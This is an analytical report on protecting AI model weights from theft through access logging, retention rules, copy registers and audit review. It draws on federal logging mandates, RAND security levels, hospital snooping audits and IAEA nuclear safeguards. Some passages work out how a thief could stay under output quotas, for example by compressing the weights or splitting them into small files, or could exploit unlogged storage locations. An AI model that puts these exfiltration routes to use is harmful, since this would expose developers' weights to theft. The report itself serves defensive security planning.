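The new retention rules are inconsistent. An appendix to M-26-14 sets a minimum of six months of searchable logs for every agency, but the maturity scale requires only three months at Level 3 and six at Level 4. Level 3 is the highest level with a deadline, so an agency could meet every deadline on the scale and still fall short of the six-month minimum.

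Reporting by system is fairer to an agency that has finished 98 per cent of the work, but it allows gaps that would be dangerous for weights. At Level 3, an agency's central inventory must include 90 per cent of a system's equipment and software, and the agency must have the required logs for 90 per cent of what is in the inventory, so 19 per cent of the system could be unlogged. At Level 4, both figures rise to 95 per cent, which could still leave nearly 10 per cent unlogged. A developer that logged 19 of its 20 storage locations for weights would score 95 per cent, but a thief could still steal the weights from the unlogged location. The only acceptable target is every location, which is practical only if there are few of them.

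The new deadlines depended on CISA's guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), a technology supplier's blog post, gives the guidance's publication date as 20 August 2026. Agencies therefore have until 18 November to submit logging plans and until 18 December to reach Level 1. The Level 2 and Level 3 deadlines are 16 February and 6 July 2027. One analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned how much harm OMB might do by withdrawing the old rules before the new ones were in place. Almost seven months separate the withdrawal from the Level 1 deadline, and no one will be able to judge for some time whether agencies comply better with the new memorandum.

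CISA's guidance may also be useful to AI developers. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to measure their logging against it. The guidance may be more directly relevant to a developer that operates an AI service for an agency. M-26-14 covers systems that outside companies run on an agency's behalf, so the developer may have to supply logs from that service. The memorandum exempts national security systems, however, and would not apply to the developer's other copies of the weights.

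### How long to keep records of weight access

Under M-21-31's retention period, the running example would have about 183 GB of piece-read records in active storage and 274 GB in cold storage, or 457 GB in total. M-26-14 would require only the most recent 183 GB. OMB shortened the period because agencies were struggling to store enormous logs. A developer has little reason to follow the shorter rule, because the 274 GB it would save is about a seventh of the size of one copy of its weights.

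When the SolarWinds campaign became public, the earliest relevant log entries were about 15 months old. An agency that followed the 2021 rules would still have had them in cold storage, but one that kept logs only for the shorter 2026 minimum could have deleted them three months earlier. Even 30 months of logs would not have covered the full period of almost three years when the Microsoft storage link was public.

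More detailed records need a shorter retention period. If the kernel logs every 1-megabyte read, it produces 500 GB of records a day, or about 456 TB over 30 months. The developer could keep those records for 90 days, which would take 45 TB, and keep the gateway's and KMS's records for several years. It should not follow the federal rule on network traffic. The example's routine loads move 1,000 TB a day, so a 72-hour recording would take up 3,000 TB, and the developer would have to guard the roughly 1,500 copies of the encrypted weights it contained.

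The developer has to keep supporting records for as long as it keeps the access log. These include records of restarts, software releases, approvals and staff changes, as well as the salts and saved tree heads needed for Merkle proofs. If the scheduler deletes its history after six months, an investigator who looks into group 212's extra load a year later can prove that the load happened but cannot check whether a restart caused it.

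### RAND's measures for AI developers

RAND's 2024 study lists measures for each of its security levels. RAND states that the levels are benchmarks for comparing security measures with their likely results and are not a formal standard, so a developer cannot be certified against them. Each level includes everything from the levels below:

| Level | Copies of the weights | Logging and monitoring |
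|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Servers only; the developer blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them | Record every sensitive interaction in a "write-but-no-edit system" |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations; several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy | Record each approved copy; review samples by hand; use software to flag anomalies |
| SL4 | Physically separate systems with a few controlled connections | Use hardware to prevent edits to monitoring logs; raise an alert for anything outside known patterns |
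| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights | No additional monitoring measure |

Write-protected logging therefore begins at SL2, the second-lowest level. RAND's definition of sensitive interactions includes direct access to the weights, access to code that can read them, and access to any code or setting that affects the system's security. If an engineer changes the gateway's software to skip a log entry, the log should record that change, even if it misses the later reads.

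"Write-but-no-edit" is broad enough that it might cover even a storage service whose administrators can lift the retention lock. At SL4, RAND suggests sending the logs through a one-way link to a separate network. None of RAND's logging measures requires hash chains, Merkle proofs or outside witnesses. A developer could follow them all and still be unable to show an investigator that its own staff had not removed entries from the archive.

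At SL3, RAND expects developers to prevent even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. One way is to let researchers run any code on a protected server that limits how much data comes out. RAND gives the example of a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with no more than 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove 50 GB a month, and would need 40 months to take the running example's 2 TB file. RAND warns that a model compressed to 4 bits per weight may work nearly as well. If the original uses 2 bytes per weight, the compressed version would be 500 GB and could be taken in ten months, with each account staying within its quota. To notice the theft, the developer would need to record the output from every account and add it up over most of a year.

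A limit on output can also conflict with logging. At SL4, RAND proposes hardware that caps all continuous output from the protected systems, for example at 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, though it says the right percentage needs more research. For a 2 TB file, a 5 per cent cap would allow 100 GB a year, but the example's read records alone come to 183 GB. The developer could keep the log archive inside the protected area, but the same intruder might then reach both the weights and the log. It could instead shorten the entries or send out only tree heads. One 500-byte tree head a minute would come to about 0.26 GB a year, and an investigator could later use the tree heads to check the entries kept inside.

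RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has a reason to use. Any read of that copy should trigger an alert. Because the fake is never loaded for routine work, there is no need to distinguish theft from normal use. RAND notes that many experts think such traps are ineffective, and an attacker who already knows where the real weights are can ignore the fake.

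Developers who rely on a single checklist can miss logging. The table of controls for model weights in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has 19 entries, covering encryption, backups, access rights, physical security and software updates. It includes a central inventory of models but no log of who reads them.

### Why the SL5 draft leaves out auditing

In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues adapt NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue that sorts security controls into families. They cover ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply chains. They leave out the audit and accountability family, which covers logging, but this first version includes only measures with long lead times, and they expect SL5 to need most of the controls in existing high-security standards as well.

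The task force's online *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from one of those standards, Impact Level 6, which the US Department of Defense uses for cloud companies that handle information classified as secret. Impact Level 6 should supply ordinary audit controls, but it was not designed for files that 500 groups of machines legitimately load every day. A later version of the SL5 standard would have to settle questions specific to weights, such as whether one record may cover a whole load and who outside the company holds the tree heads.

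Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The federal experience suggests that six months is short for logging, since 20 of 23 agencies missed a two-year deadline. A developer has far fewer systems to cover, but it may have to move every copy of the weights behind a gateway, rewrite research tools that read the weights directly, and install one-way links. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights.

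Unlike with most other defences, a developer also cannot add logging retrospectively. A log installed in 2028 cannot show whether somebody copied the weights in 2027. If a developer expects ever to need a record of who had access to a model, it has to start recording when it saves the first checkpoint. That is a good reason to set up logging early, even though the equipment is quick to buy.

### Developers' statements and evidence of what they do

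The SL5 draft's acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues add that the people listed do not necessarily endorse the whole document. Their help with the draft does not commit their companies to its requirements.

Anthropic has gone further in public. It has advised the industry to use temporary access that a coworker approves, and it has outlined an early design for a keyserver for approved software. Neither shows whether Anthropic records every read of its weights, how long it keeps the records, or who could delete them. OpenAI responded to reports of security lapses by saying that it invests heavily in security, which gives outsiders even less to check.

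Anthropic's figures on how many agent decisions its software screens and blocks are closer to evidence of practice, because they imply a working system that records those decisions. But the figures are self-reported, and they cover agents' actions in general, not the share of routes to the weights that produces a record.

Some evidence from 2025 suggests that developers' security practices fell short of the benchmarks. In informal remarks that May, Thiergart said that most leading developers were near the end of SL2 but that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out at that level. Developers may have moved those copies since, but the remarks illustrate why a claim to have reached a level is hard to interpret without a list of the measures in place.

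GAO's review of the agencies is a useful model for checking such claims. GAO compared each agency with published requirements, named the agencies at each tier and gave their reasons for falling short. An auditor could do the same for a developer without revealing anything about its models. The auditor could report how many storage locations hold weights, how many of them the log covers, how long the developer keeps entries, and how often logging stopped during the year. The auditor could also report whether they tried to read a piece of the weights without leaving a record, and whether they succeeded.

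## Finding misuse by authorised users: the hospital record

Once a developer logs every read of its weights, someone has to work out which reads were improper, including those by authorised users. Hospitals have long faced the same problem. Their staff can open far more patient records than they need, and some look up neighbours, colleagues and people in the news. Hospitals log who opened each record and search the log afterwards for such snooping.

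### Why hospitals let staff look

A nurse treating an unconscious patient can't wait for someone to approve access to the patient's record. Hospitals also struggle to specify in advance who will need which record. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011), a study of the access log at the University of Michigan Health System, notes that medical students and junior doctors may change departments as often as once a week. An outdated rule could block someone who is treating the patient, so hospitals typically give access to many more people than have a reason to use it. In Britain, a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* says that the health service (NHS) cannot block named staff from their relatives' records but audits all access.

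Many hospitals use a "break the glass" step for records that need more protection. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* describes a pop-up that asks for a reason when an employee tries to open a very sensitive record, or the record of a patient outside their team's care. The employee can open the record immediately, and the hospital reviews the access later.

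In the United States, the audit-control rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a single sentence in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*. It requires organisations to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. The same section requires a unique identifier for each user and a procedure for getting information in an emergency. The section does not specify what a log entry must contain, how many entries someone must examine, or how to protect the log from the hospital's own administrators. The government has proposed amendments but has moved the target date for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

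### Watch lists, matches and outliers

Fabbri and LeFevre found that hospitals commonly searched their logs only after a complaint, or monitored the records of famous patients. A watch list is practical because a reviewer can check every access to so few records. However, it doesn't detect staff looking up patients who aren't famous, such as their own neighbours.

Software can search for such cases by comparing staff and patient details. NHS England suggests flagging an employee who opens the record of a colleague, a relative or someone who lives nearby, or several records with the same surname. It also suggests flagging records that have been inactive for over a year, and children's records opened by staff who have no role with children. These flags miss an employee who looks up a former partner with a different surname in another town. They also produce false alarms, since a nurse may treat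 several unrelated patients called Smith.

Statistical methods look for unusual behaviour, such as an employee who opens far more records than usual. Fabbri and LeFevre describe one method that compares each employee with others who open similar records. It may find someone who snoops constantly, but it is unlikely to find an employee who works normally for years and looks up one neighbour. An unusual number of accesses can also have an innocent cause. Henrys reports in *NHS staff snooping on medical records is ‘disgraceful breach of patient trust’* that in 2026 about 40 employees of Cambridge University Hospitals opened the record of a three-year-old boy hurt in a crocodile pit. The hospital had to investigate whether each had a legitimate reason.

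### Explanation-based auditing

Fabbri and LeFevre's method looks for a clinical reason for each access and leaves people to examine the accesses that have none. An explanation is a chain of records that connects the patient to the employee. For example:

- The patient had an appointment with the employee.
- The patient had an appointment with a doctor who works with the employee.
- The employee had opened the same patient's record before.

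Each of these is a template, meaning a database query that software can run against the whole log. An appointment with an unrelated doctor does not count, because it gives this employee no reason to look.

The researchers tested the method on one week of the Michigan log, which contained about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The hospital's data did not show which nurses worked with which doctors, so the researchers used software to infer working groups from the first six days of the log by finding employees who opened the same patients' records. They then tested the groups on the seventh day.

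| Accesses | Explanations used | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointments, visits and documents involving the employee, plus repeat accesses | 90% |
| All, on day seven | The same, plus working groups | Over 94% |
| First by that employee to that patient | Appointments, visits and documents involving the employee | 11% |
| First, on day seven | Templates found by software, using working groups and orders for tests and drugs | About 73% |

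If the seventh day was typical, explaining 94 per cent of accesses leaves about 270,000 unexplained each week. Reviewing them at one minute each would occupy more than 110 full-time employees. Most were probably legitimate. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesia and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines across the hospital. The data did not record which patients those nurses had treated.

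With added data on tests, drugs and X-rays, the simplest templates explained 34 per cent of first accesses on the seventh day, up from 13 per cent. But broader explanations can also cover improper accesses. To measure this, the researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With one set of working groups, about 93 per cent of the accesses that the templates explained were real, but this fell to 66 per cent when the researchers added the new data. Real snooping may be harder to distinguish from proper access than random pairs are, because employees often look up people they know, including patients on their own ward.

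Repeat accesses, which make up most of the log, are a further weakness because the template counts an employee's first look at a record as the reason for the second. A hospital should accept that reason only if it has also found a reason for the first look.

### From a flag to a finding

In April 2025 a driver killed 11 people at a festival in Vancouver. *Privacy breaches following the Lapu Lapu Day Festival* (2026), a report by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC, found that 36 health workers had improperly opened the records of 16 patients in 71 incidents. Privacy staff examined the audit logs, asked supervisors whether each access was part of the employee's job, and interviewed the employees. In about half of the incidents, the employee admitted to looking out of curiosity. Others claimed a work reason, but their employers investigated and rejected it.

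Several employees had clicked on a notice falsely confirming that they had a legitimate need to see the record. The notice did not stop them, but it gave their employers evidence of a false statement. After one health authority added warnings to the patients' records, investigators found no further snooping on them, though staff may have lost interest by then. The health authorities disciplined all of their employees who had snooped, mostly with suspensions.

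Global News' *After tragedy, Lapu Lapu victims were victims of ‘snooping’ at hospitals* reports that the first breaches occurred on the day of the attack, audits began within days, and the commissioner received the first breach report on 30 April, four days after the attack. The hospitals were quick because they knew which patients would attract attention. Henrys reports that a Nottingham hospital trust announced in May 2026 that it had dismissed 11 employees and acted against 14 more for opening the records of people killed in 2023. The announcement came almost three years after the killings, but that does not show when the trust first noticed the snooping.

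Known cases cannot show how long snooping usually goes unnoticed, because they exclude snooping that nobody has found. Eastern Eye's *NHS makes a major change after staff were caught snooping* reports that health bodies notified the UK's data regulator of 1,445 cases between 2019 and 2025, and that 140 English trusts dismissed 214 employees over five years. The regulator calls such access rare, but these figures include only what the trusts detected. A security expert quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS staff to face sack or prison for unlawful patient data access* thinks trusts struggle to audit their systems.

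False alarms have become more serious for NHS staff. In September 2026, NHS England told trusts to suspend staff suspected of snooping on patient records and cut off their access during the investigation (*NHS staff suspected of snooping on patient records to be immediately suspended*). The previous month, the NHS had revised its guidance to give examples of lawful access after the doctors' union asked for clarifications (Pye, 2026, *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records*). A developer that adopted immediate suspension would need equally clear rules, or engineers might avoid legitimate work on the weights.

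### A trial of e-mail warnings

A much milder response can work well on curious employees. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees whom a large academic medical centre's monitoring system had flagged between January and July 2018. The centre e-mailed 219 of them on the night of the access, telling them that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violated privacy. The other 225 received no e-mail, and the centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

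Four of the warned employees (2 per cent) snooped again during the seven months, compared with 90 of the others (40 per cent). Those 90 committed 326 further violations, of which 313 involved the same patient as before. If the hospital had used the repeat-access template without checking the first look, the software would have marked nearly all of these 326 violations as explained.

Jiang and colleagues write that the centre chose whom to warn at random, although they label the trial non-randomised. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The trial covered only one centre and counted only violations the monitoring system flagged, so a warned employee who began using a colleague's login might have escaped notice. Even so, the difference between 2 and 40 per cent is large enough to suggest that many employees stop once they know someone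 is checking.

*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of 303 people at a Taiwanese medical centre, also found that the certainty and severity of punishment both predicted whether employees intended to follow the privacy policy, though intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour.

### A patient who could not prove who had looked

The applicant in *I v. Finland* (European Court of Human Rights, 2008) was a nurse who was treated for HIV at the hospital where she worked. In 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. At the time, any hospital staff member could open the patient register. She later asked the county authorities to find out who had read her record, but the hospital couldn't tell them. Its system kept only the five most recent consultations, listed them by department instead of by person, and deleted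 even those when the file went back to the archive.

She sued the health authority responsible for the register and lost. Finland's Court of Appeal believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but found no firm evidence that anyone had read the record unlawfully. It ordered her to pay more than €5,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

The European Court ruled in 2008 that Finland had violated her right to respect for her private life. It held that placing the burden of proving the leak on her ignored the hospital's deficient record-keeping, and that a log of everyone who had opened her file would have put her in a better position. It awarded her almost €34,000, including costs. The court also required protection that would "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access occurring in the first place", so it did not treat logging as a substitute for restricting access.

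A log that kept only the five latest reads would be even less useful for weights. In the running example, serving groups read piece 0417 about once every three minutes. If a thief read it at 03:10, routine reads would push the thief's entry out of the log by about 03:25.

### How much a person would have to review

The developer in the running example has better data than a hospital, because most reads of its weights follow a restart or a software release that another system has recorded. Suppose software can explain 99.9 per cent of the reads. The number left for people to review depends on whether they examine pieces or whole loads:

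| What people review | Total a day | Left if software explains 99.9% | Left if software explains 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads of single pieces | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Whole-file loads | 500 | 1 every two days | 30 |

Reviewing 1,000 unexplained reads a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours of work daily, or more than ten full-time reviewers. Reviewing each load as a whole is far easier because all 2,000 of its reads have the same cause. If the scheduler fails to record one restart every two days, the result is an average of 1,000 unexplained reads a day, but a reviewer has only one missing restart to investigate every two days.

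The developer still has to review reads outside whole-file loads separately, with a running count of distinct pieces to catch gradual copying.

Even at one flag every two days, almost every alarm will be false. If 0.1 per cent of the example's 182,500 loads a year are innocent but unexplained, and the software also flags a single theft, reviewers will see about 183 false alarms and one real one. After clearing a hundred alarms caused by unrecorded restarts, a reviewer may clear the next one without much thought. The developer can reduce this risk by fixing whatever causes the scheduler to lose records, and by requiring reviewers to find the cause of each unexplained load before they close the case.

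### Reasons that software can check

Explanation-based auditing suits weights if the developer uses stricter templates. In the Michigan study, one appointment could explain any number of accesses. If the developer copied that rule, group 212's restart at 03:09 would explain both the load at 03:10 and a thief's second load three minutes later. Each restart should therefore explain only one load by one group. The developer should also drop the repeat-access template, because every serving group has loaded the file before.

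The developer can require engineers to state a reason for reading the weights. Fabbri and LeFevre rejected this for hospitals because typing a reason for every access would burden doctors, but few engineers need to open weight files by hand. The reason should refer to something the gateway can verify, such as "crash ticket 7120, pieces 0400 to 0419". The gateway can check that someone else opened the ticket before the request, that it concerns this model, and that the engineer is assigned to it. An outsider with a stolen staff identity might still cite a genuine ticket, but could not just click a box as the hospital workers in Vancouver did.

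Some hospital flags also suit model weights. An old checkpoint that nobody has opened for a year resembles an inactive patient record, and someone should ask the reason for any read of it. Break-the-glass access, which lets one employee override the controls, is less suitable. Hospitals allow it because a delay could kill a patient, but a delay in opening weights usually means a longer outage. The two-person rule should therefore apply even to urgent reads.

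### No patient and perhaps no second offence

The Finnish nurse suspected a leak because her colleagues hinted at her illness. With model weights, there is no patient who might notice that someone has read them, so the developer's own reviewers have to find the misuse. Hospitals can also learn what snooping looks like from hundreds of confirmed cases, whereas few thefts of weights are public. The developer can partly make up for the lack of known cases by having trusted employees carry out improper reads without warning the reviewers, and counting how many the reviewers find.

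The e-mail trial measured how many employees snooped a second time, but a thief who copies the whole weight file within half an hour has no need to return, and a warning that night would come too late. The warning would help against a thief who takes 20 of the 2,000 pieces a day, since 99 per cent of the file would not yet have been copied.

For whole-file loads, the developer should therefore check the explanation before the KMS releases the key. If the scheduler has no unused restart for group 212, the KMS can refuse the request until someone finds out why. A hospital can't safely withhold an emergency patient's record this way, but wrongly refusing a load leaves only one of the developer's 500 serving groups idle while an engineer investigates.

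## Continuity of knowledge: nuclear safeguards and the custody of weights

Reviewers can explain every entry in an access log and still miss the theft of a copy that nobody knew existed. A developer therefore needs an inventory of all copies of the weights as well as an access log. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, has carried out inspections since 1962 and has encountered false declarations of material, broken seals and, in Iran, a long gap in its records.

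### Declared inventories and the material balance

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. Its first report covers all of its material, and later reports, normally due within 30 days of the end of each month, list the changes. The operator of a plant divides it into areas, measures the material entering or leaving each area, and periodically measures all the material inside.

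In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives the equation that connects these measurements:

`MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE`

PB is the amount present at the start of the period, X is what the operator added, Y is what it removed, and PE is what it finds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a store begins the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, its books show 550 kg. If the operator finds only 548 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

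Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, so the MUF for a store of assemblies should be zero. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to account for, because measurements are inexact and some material sticks to the pipes. For a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the agency expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. If the plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, the uncertainty is about 8 kg, roughly the amount from which the agency thinks someone might be able to make a bomb. A plant that had lost a bomb's worth of plutonium could therefore report the same MUF as one that had lost none.

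A material balance also cannot reveal material that a country never declared. In the 1990s, after undeclared material turned up in some countries it already inspected, the agency began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. One method is to wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of nuclear work. A developer has the same two tasks, because every entry in its list of copies of the weights may be correct even if the list omits a copy.

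### Cameras, seals and continuity of knowledge

A measurement shows what was in a container on one day. Inspectors seal containers and leave cameras running so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit. The seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken, verifiable record that an item's identity and location have remained as the operator declared. The IAEA glossary has no separate entry for the phrase but uses it to define containment (walls, containers and other structures that prevent undetected access to an item) and surveillance (observation by inspectors or recording devices).

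*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, a paper from Purdue University and two US national laboratories, treats confidence in such a record as a matter of degree. That confidence depends on how long ago someone measured the item, what the devices observed, whether their data are authentic, the known ways the equipment can fail, and how much data of different kinds there is.

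Some items are very hard to measure again, such as used reactor fuel that a company has welded into a canister for long-term storage. For these, the agency normally uses two devices, to make the record more reliable and reduce the need to check the contents again. Suppose a seal and a camera each have a 1 in 100 chance of missing an intrusion. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 1 in 10,000. But most of this benefit disappears if one power cut can stop both devices or one dishonest technician maintains both. The storage gateway's log and the KMS log are a comparable pair for weights, provided that different people administer them.

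### The life of a seal

A seal is useful only as part of a procedure:

1. An inspector passes a loop of wire or optical fibre through the parts of the container that open, and closes the loop with the seal.
2. The inspector records the seal's identity. Each seal has a number and unique markings on its body, so a forger has to reproduce more than the number. Electronic seals also monitor the loop continuously, record each opening and closing, and protect the data cryptographically.
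3. At a later visit, an inspector examines the container, the loop and the seal. All three matter because an intruder may have cut through the container and left the seal alone. Inspectors can check some seals on site and send others to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.
4. If someone breaks a seal or may have to break one, the agency expects to hear by the fastest means available.

A worker may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove that anyone took material. Inspectors measure the material again to check whether any is missing.

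### How easily people defeat seals

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing the container with the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected. The intruder mainly has to fool the person who checks the seal.

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested how difficult seals were to defeat. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported on 94 seals, both passive and electronic, from commercial makers and the US government. Most were in widespread use, including for critical purposes. The team learned how to defeat all 94. A laboratory news release about the research gave defeat times ranging from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes. In most of the attacks, the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any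 damage. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) extended the work to another 198 seals.

These researchers were specialists, and an ordinary thief might need longer. The studies are also more than 20 years old, so they do not cover newer seals. The IAEA now assesses the vulnerability of its equipment before approving it. But the results are a strong reason not to trust an untested seal. Johnston (2006) adds that makers, sellers and users usually greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat (*Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*).

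A developer might use physical seals on encrypted backup drives kept in a safe. It should pair each seal with a camera or a record of who opened the safe, and pay somebody to try to defeat both. A hash identifies a file more reliably than any seal's markings could, but it does not change when someone reads the file. The access log therefore has to record that access, just as a broken seal shows that someone opened a container.

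### The gap in Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than the treaty required. In February 2021, after the United States had left the agreement, Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring. Some of the agency's cameras continued to record, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras, including some in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and verified the amount of uranium there by measuring it, but the agency could no longer verify how many centrifuges Iran had built.

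The agency lost track of the uranium too after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites since, and a second war began in February 2026. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote in a report of 13 November 2026 that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier.

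The agency can no longer establish where 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is or what condition it is in. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this figure is an estimate of the stock on 13 June 2025. The uranium was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, so it could contain up to 265 kg of the isotope uranium-235. That is more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency thinks might be enough for a bomb. The agency also does not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is.

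Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the IAEA has never verified it. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

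Grossi's report states that the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted its declared material. This is not a finding of diversion, and Iran denies seeking a bomb. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. It allowed two visits to its Bushehr power plant in the three months before the report. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for non-compliance. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, describes the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressing Iran on 19 November to readmit inspectors, which it had still not done.

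### Why new cameras do not fill the gap

Suppose an Iranian workshop can make up to 100 centrifuge rotors a month, and inspectors had counted 1,000 when their cameras stopped recording. A year later, Iran could have anywhere between 1,000 and 2,200. If the inspectors then reinstall the cameras, they can count every new rotor, but they still don't know how many the workshop made during that year. They can ask for the workshop's production records, but those come from the party they are checking. They can also count the rotors Iran shows them, but not any it has hidden.

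The uranium is easier to account for again. If inspectors returned, measured all 440.9 kg and confirmed that it was the original material, they would know that nobody had kept any of it for a weapon, even without a record of where it had been. The confirmation is necessary because a country could have enriched more uranium at an undeclared site to replace what it had removed. If inspectors found less than 440.9 kg, new camera images would not show when the rest had left or where it had gone.

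### A register of weight copies

A developer's counterpart to the declared inventory is a register with an entry for every stored copy of the weights, including checkpoints. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Copy | 36, an encrypted backup |
| Hash of the original weights | Begins c71e |
| Hash of the encrypted file | Begins 08d3 |
| Location | Backup store, drive 18 |
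| Responsible employee | Employee 1630 |
| Data key | Key 52 |
| Creation | 4 September 2026, approval 131 |
| Destruction | Blank until two people record the date and method |

The entry has two hashes because encrypting the same weights with different keys produces different files. A scanning program can use the hash of the encrypted file to recognise the copy without the key. The hash of the original weights shows which registered copies contain the same model.

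The 500 serving groups in the running example also hold copies in memory, but these are lost and reloaded at each restart. The register can list each group as an authorised holder, while the gateway and scheduler record each load.

A destruction record needs particular care because deleting a file does not affect earlier copies. If a copy is encrypted, the developer can also destroy its data key, including every wrapped version. Any forgotten duplicate encrypted with that key then becomes unreadable, unless somebody saved the key.

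Some nuclear operators send daily declarations to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare the plant with what the operator declared before it knew they were coming. A developer could similarly add a hash of its register to the witnessed log every day. An auditor would then scan randomly chosen storage systems, and nobody could alter the earlier register to match what the scan found.

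The IAEA also warns that a country might borrow material from one plant to hide a shortage at another during an inspection. An employee could similarly hide an extra copy of the weights by moving it to a cluster the auditor had already scanned. The auditor can prevent this by stopping file transfers between clusters during the scan or by scanning all the clusters at once.

### Finding an unregistered checkpoint

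Suppose the developer's register lists 40 stored copies on 1 September. During the month, employees record six new copies and destroy four, so the register should show 42. On 30 September, a scan of all connected storage finds 42 files that appear to contain weights. The material balance is

`MUF = (40 + 6 − 4) − 42 = 0`

The totals agree, but two errors have cancelled each other out. The developer finds them by comparing the register, the scan and the KMS log one copy at a time:

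| Files | Register | Storage scan | KMS log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 copies | Listed | Found, with the right hashes | Every key belongs to a listed copy |
| Copy 31 | Listed on a research cluster | Not found | No key release since 3 September |
| Unknown file | Not listed | Found on the same cluster | Training job 90417 created its key on 12 September |

The scheduler's records show that job 90417 crashed on 12 September. An engineer restarted it with an old script that saved an extra checkpoint to the cluster's shared disk and did not register it. The employee responsible for copy 31 says she deleted it on 20 September to make room, and the file system's log confirms this. Without that log, the developer would have to consider whether someone had moved the copy instead.

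The developer could have found the checkpoint 18 days earlier by comparing new keys with the register every day. During those 18 days, anyone with access to the shared disk could have copied the encrypted file without appearing in the gateway's log. According to the KMS log, nobody requested the file's key after the training job created it. The developer can now block that key permanently, so a thief who has only the encrypted file cannot open it. Blocking the key would not help if someone took the readable key from the training job's memory.

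Hashing 42 copies of 2 TB each means reading 84 TB. At 5 gigabytes per second, the scan takes less than five hours, so the developer could run it every night. It will not recognise a copy that someone has compressed or encrypted again, so it should also list any large file it cannot identify. It will not reach drives that are switched off, so somebody has to count those by hand and check their seals. It may also miss a copy that a thief has split into small files. The scan mainly finds forgotten copies rather than hidden ones.

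### A theft that leaves every copy in place

If someone steals 25 kg of uranium, the plant has 25 kg less, so the thief has to falsify the books, substitute something else, or hope that the operator mistakes the loss for measurement error. Someone who steals weights does not have to do any of this. Suppose a thief copies backup 36 to a machine abroad. The register still lists 42 copies, the next scan finds 42 files with the right hashes, and the MUF is still zero, because the developer cannot scan the machine that holds the extra copy.

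For the same reason, the developer cannot respond to a break in its records as a nuclear inspector would. An inspector who finds a broken seal can measure the material and may confirm that it is all there. If logging stopped for a night, the developer could check the hash of every registered copy the next morning, but the hashes would be correct whether or not someone had copied the weights. The unobserved centrifuge workshop is a closer comparison than the missing uranium, because its output could grow without anything disappearing from the declared stock.

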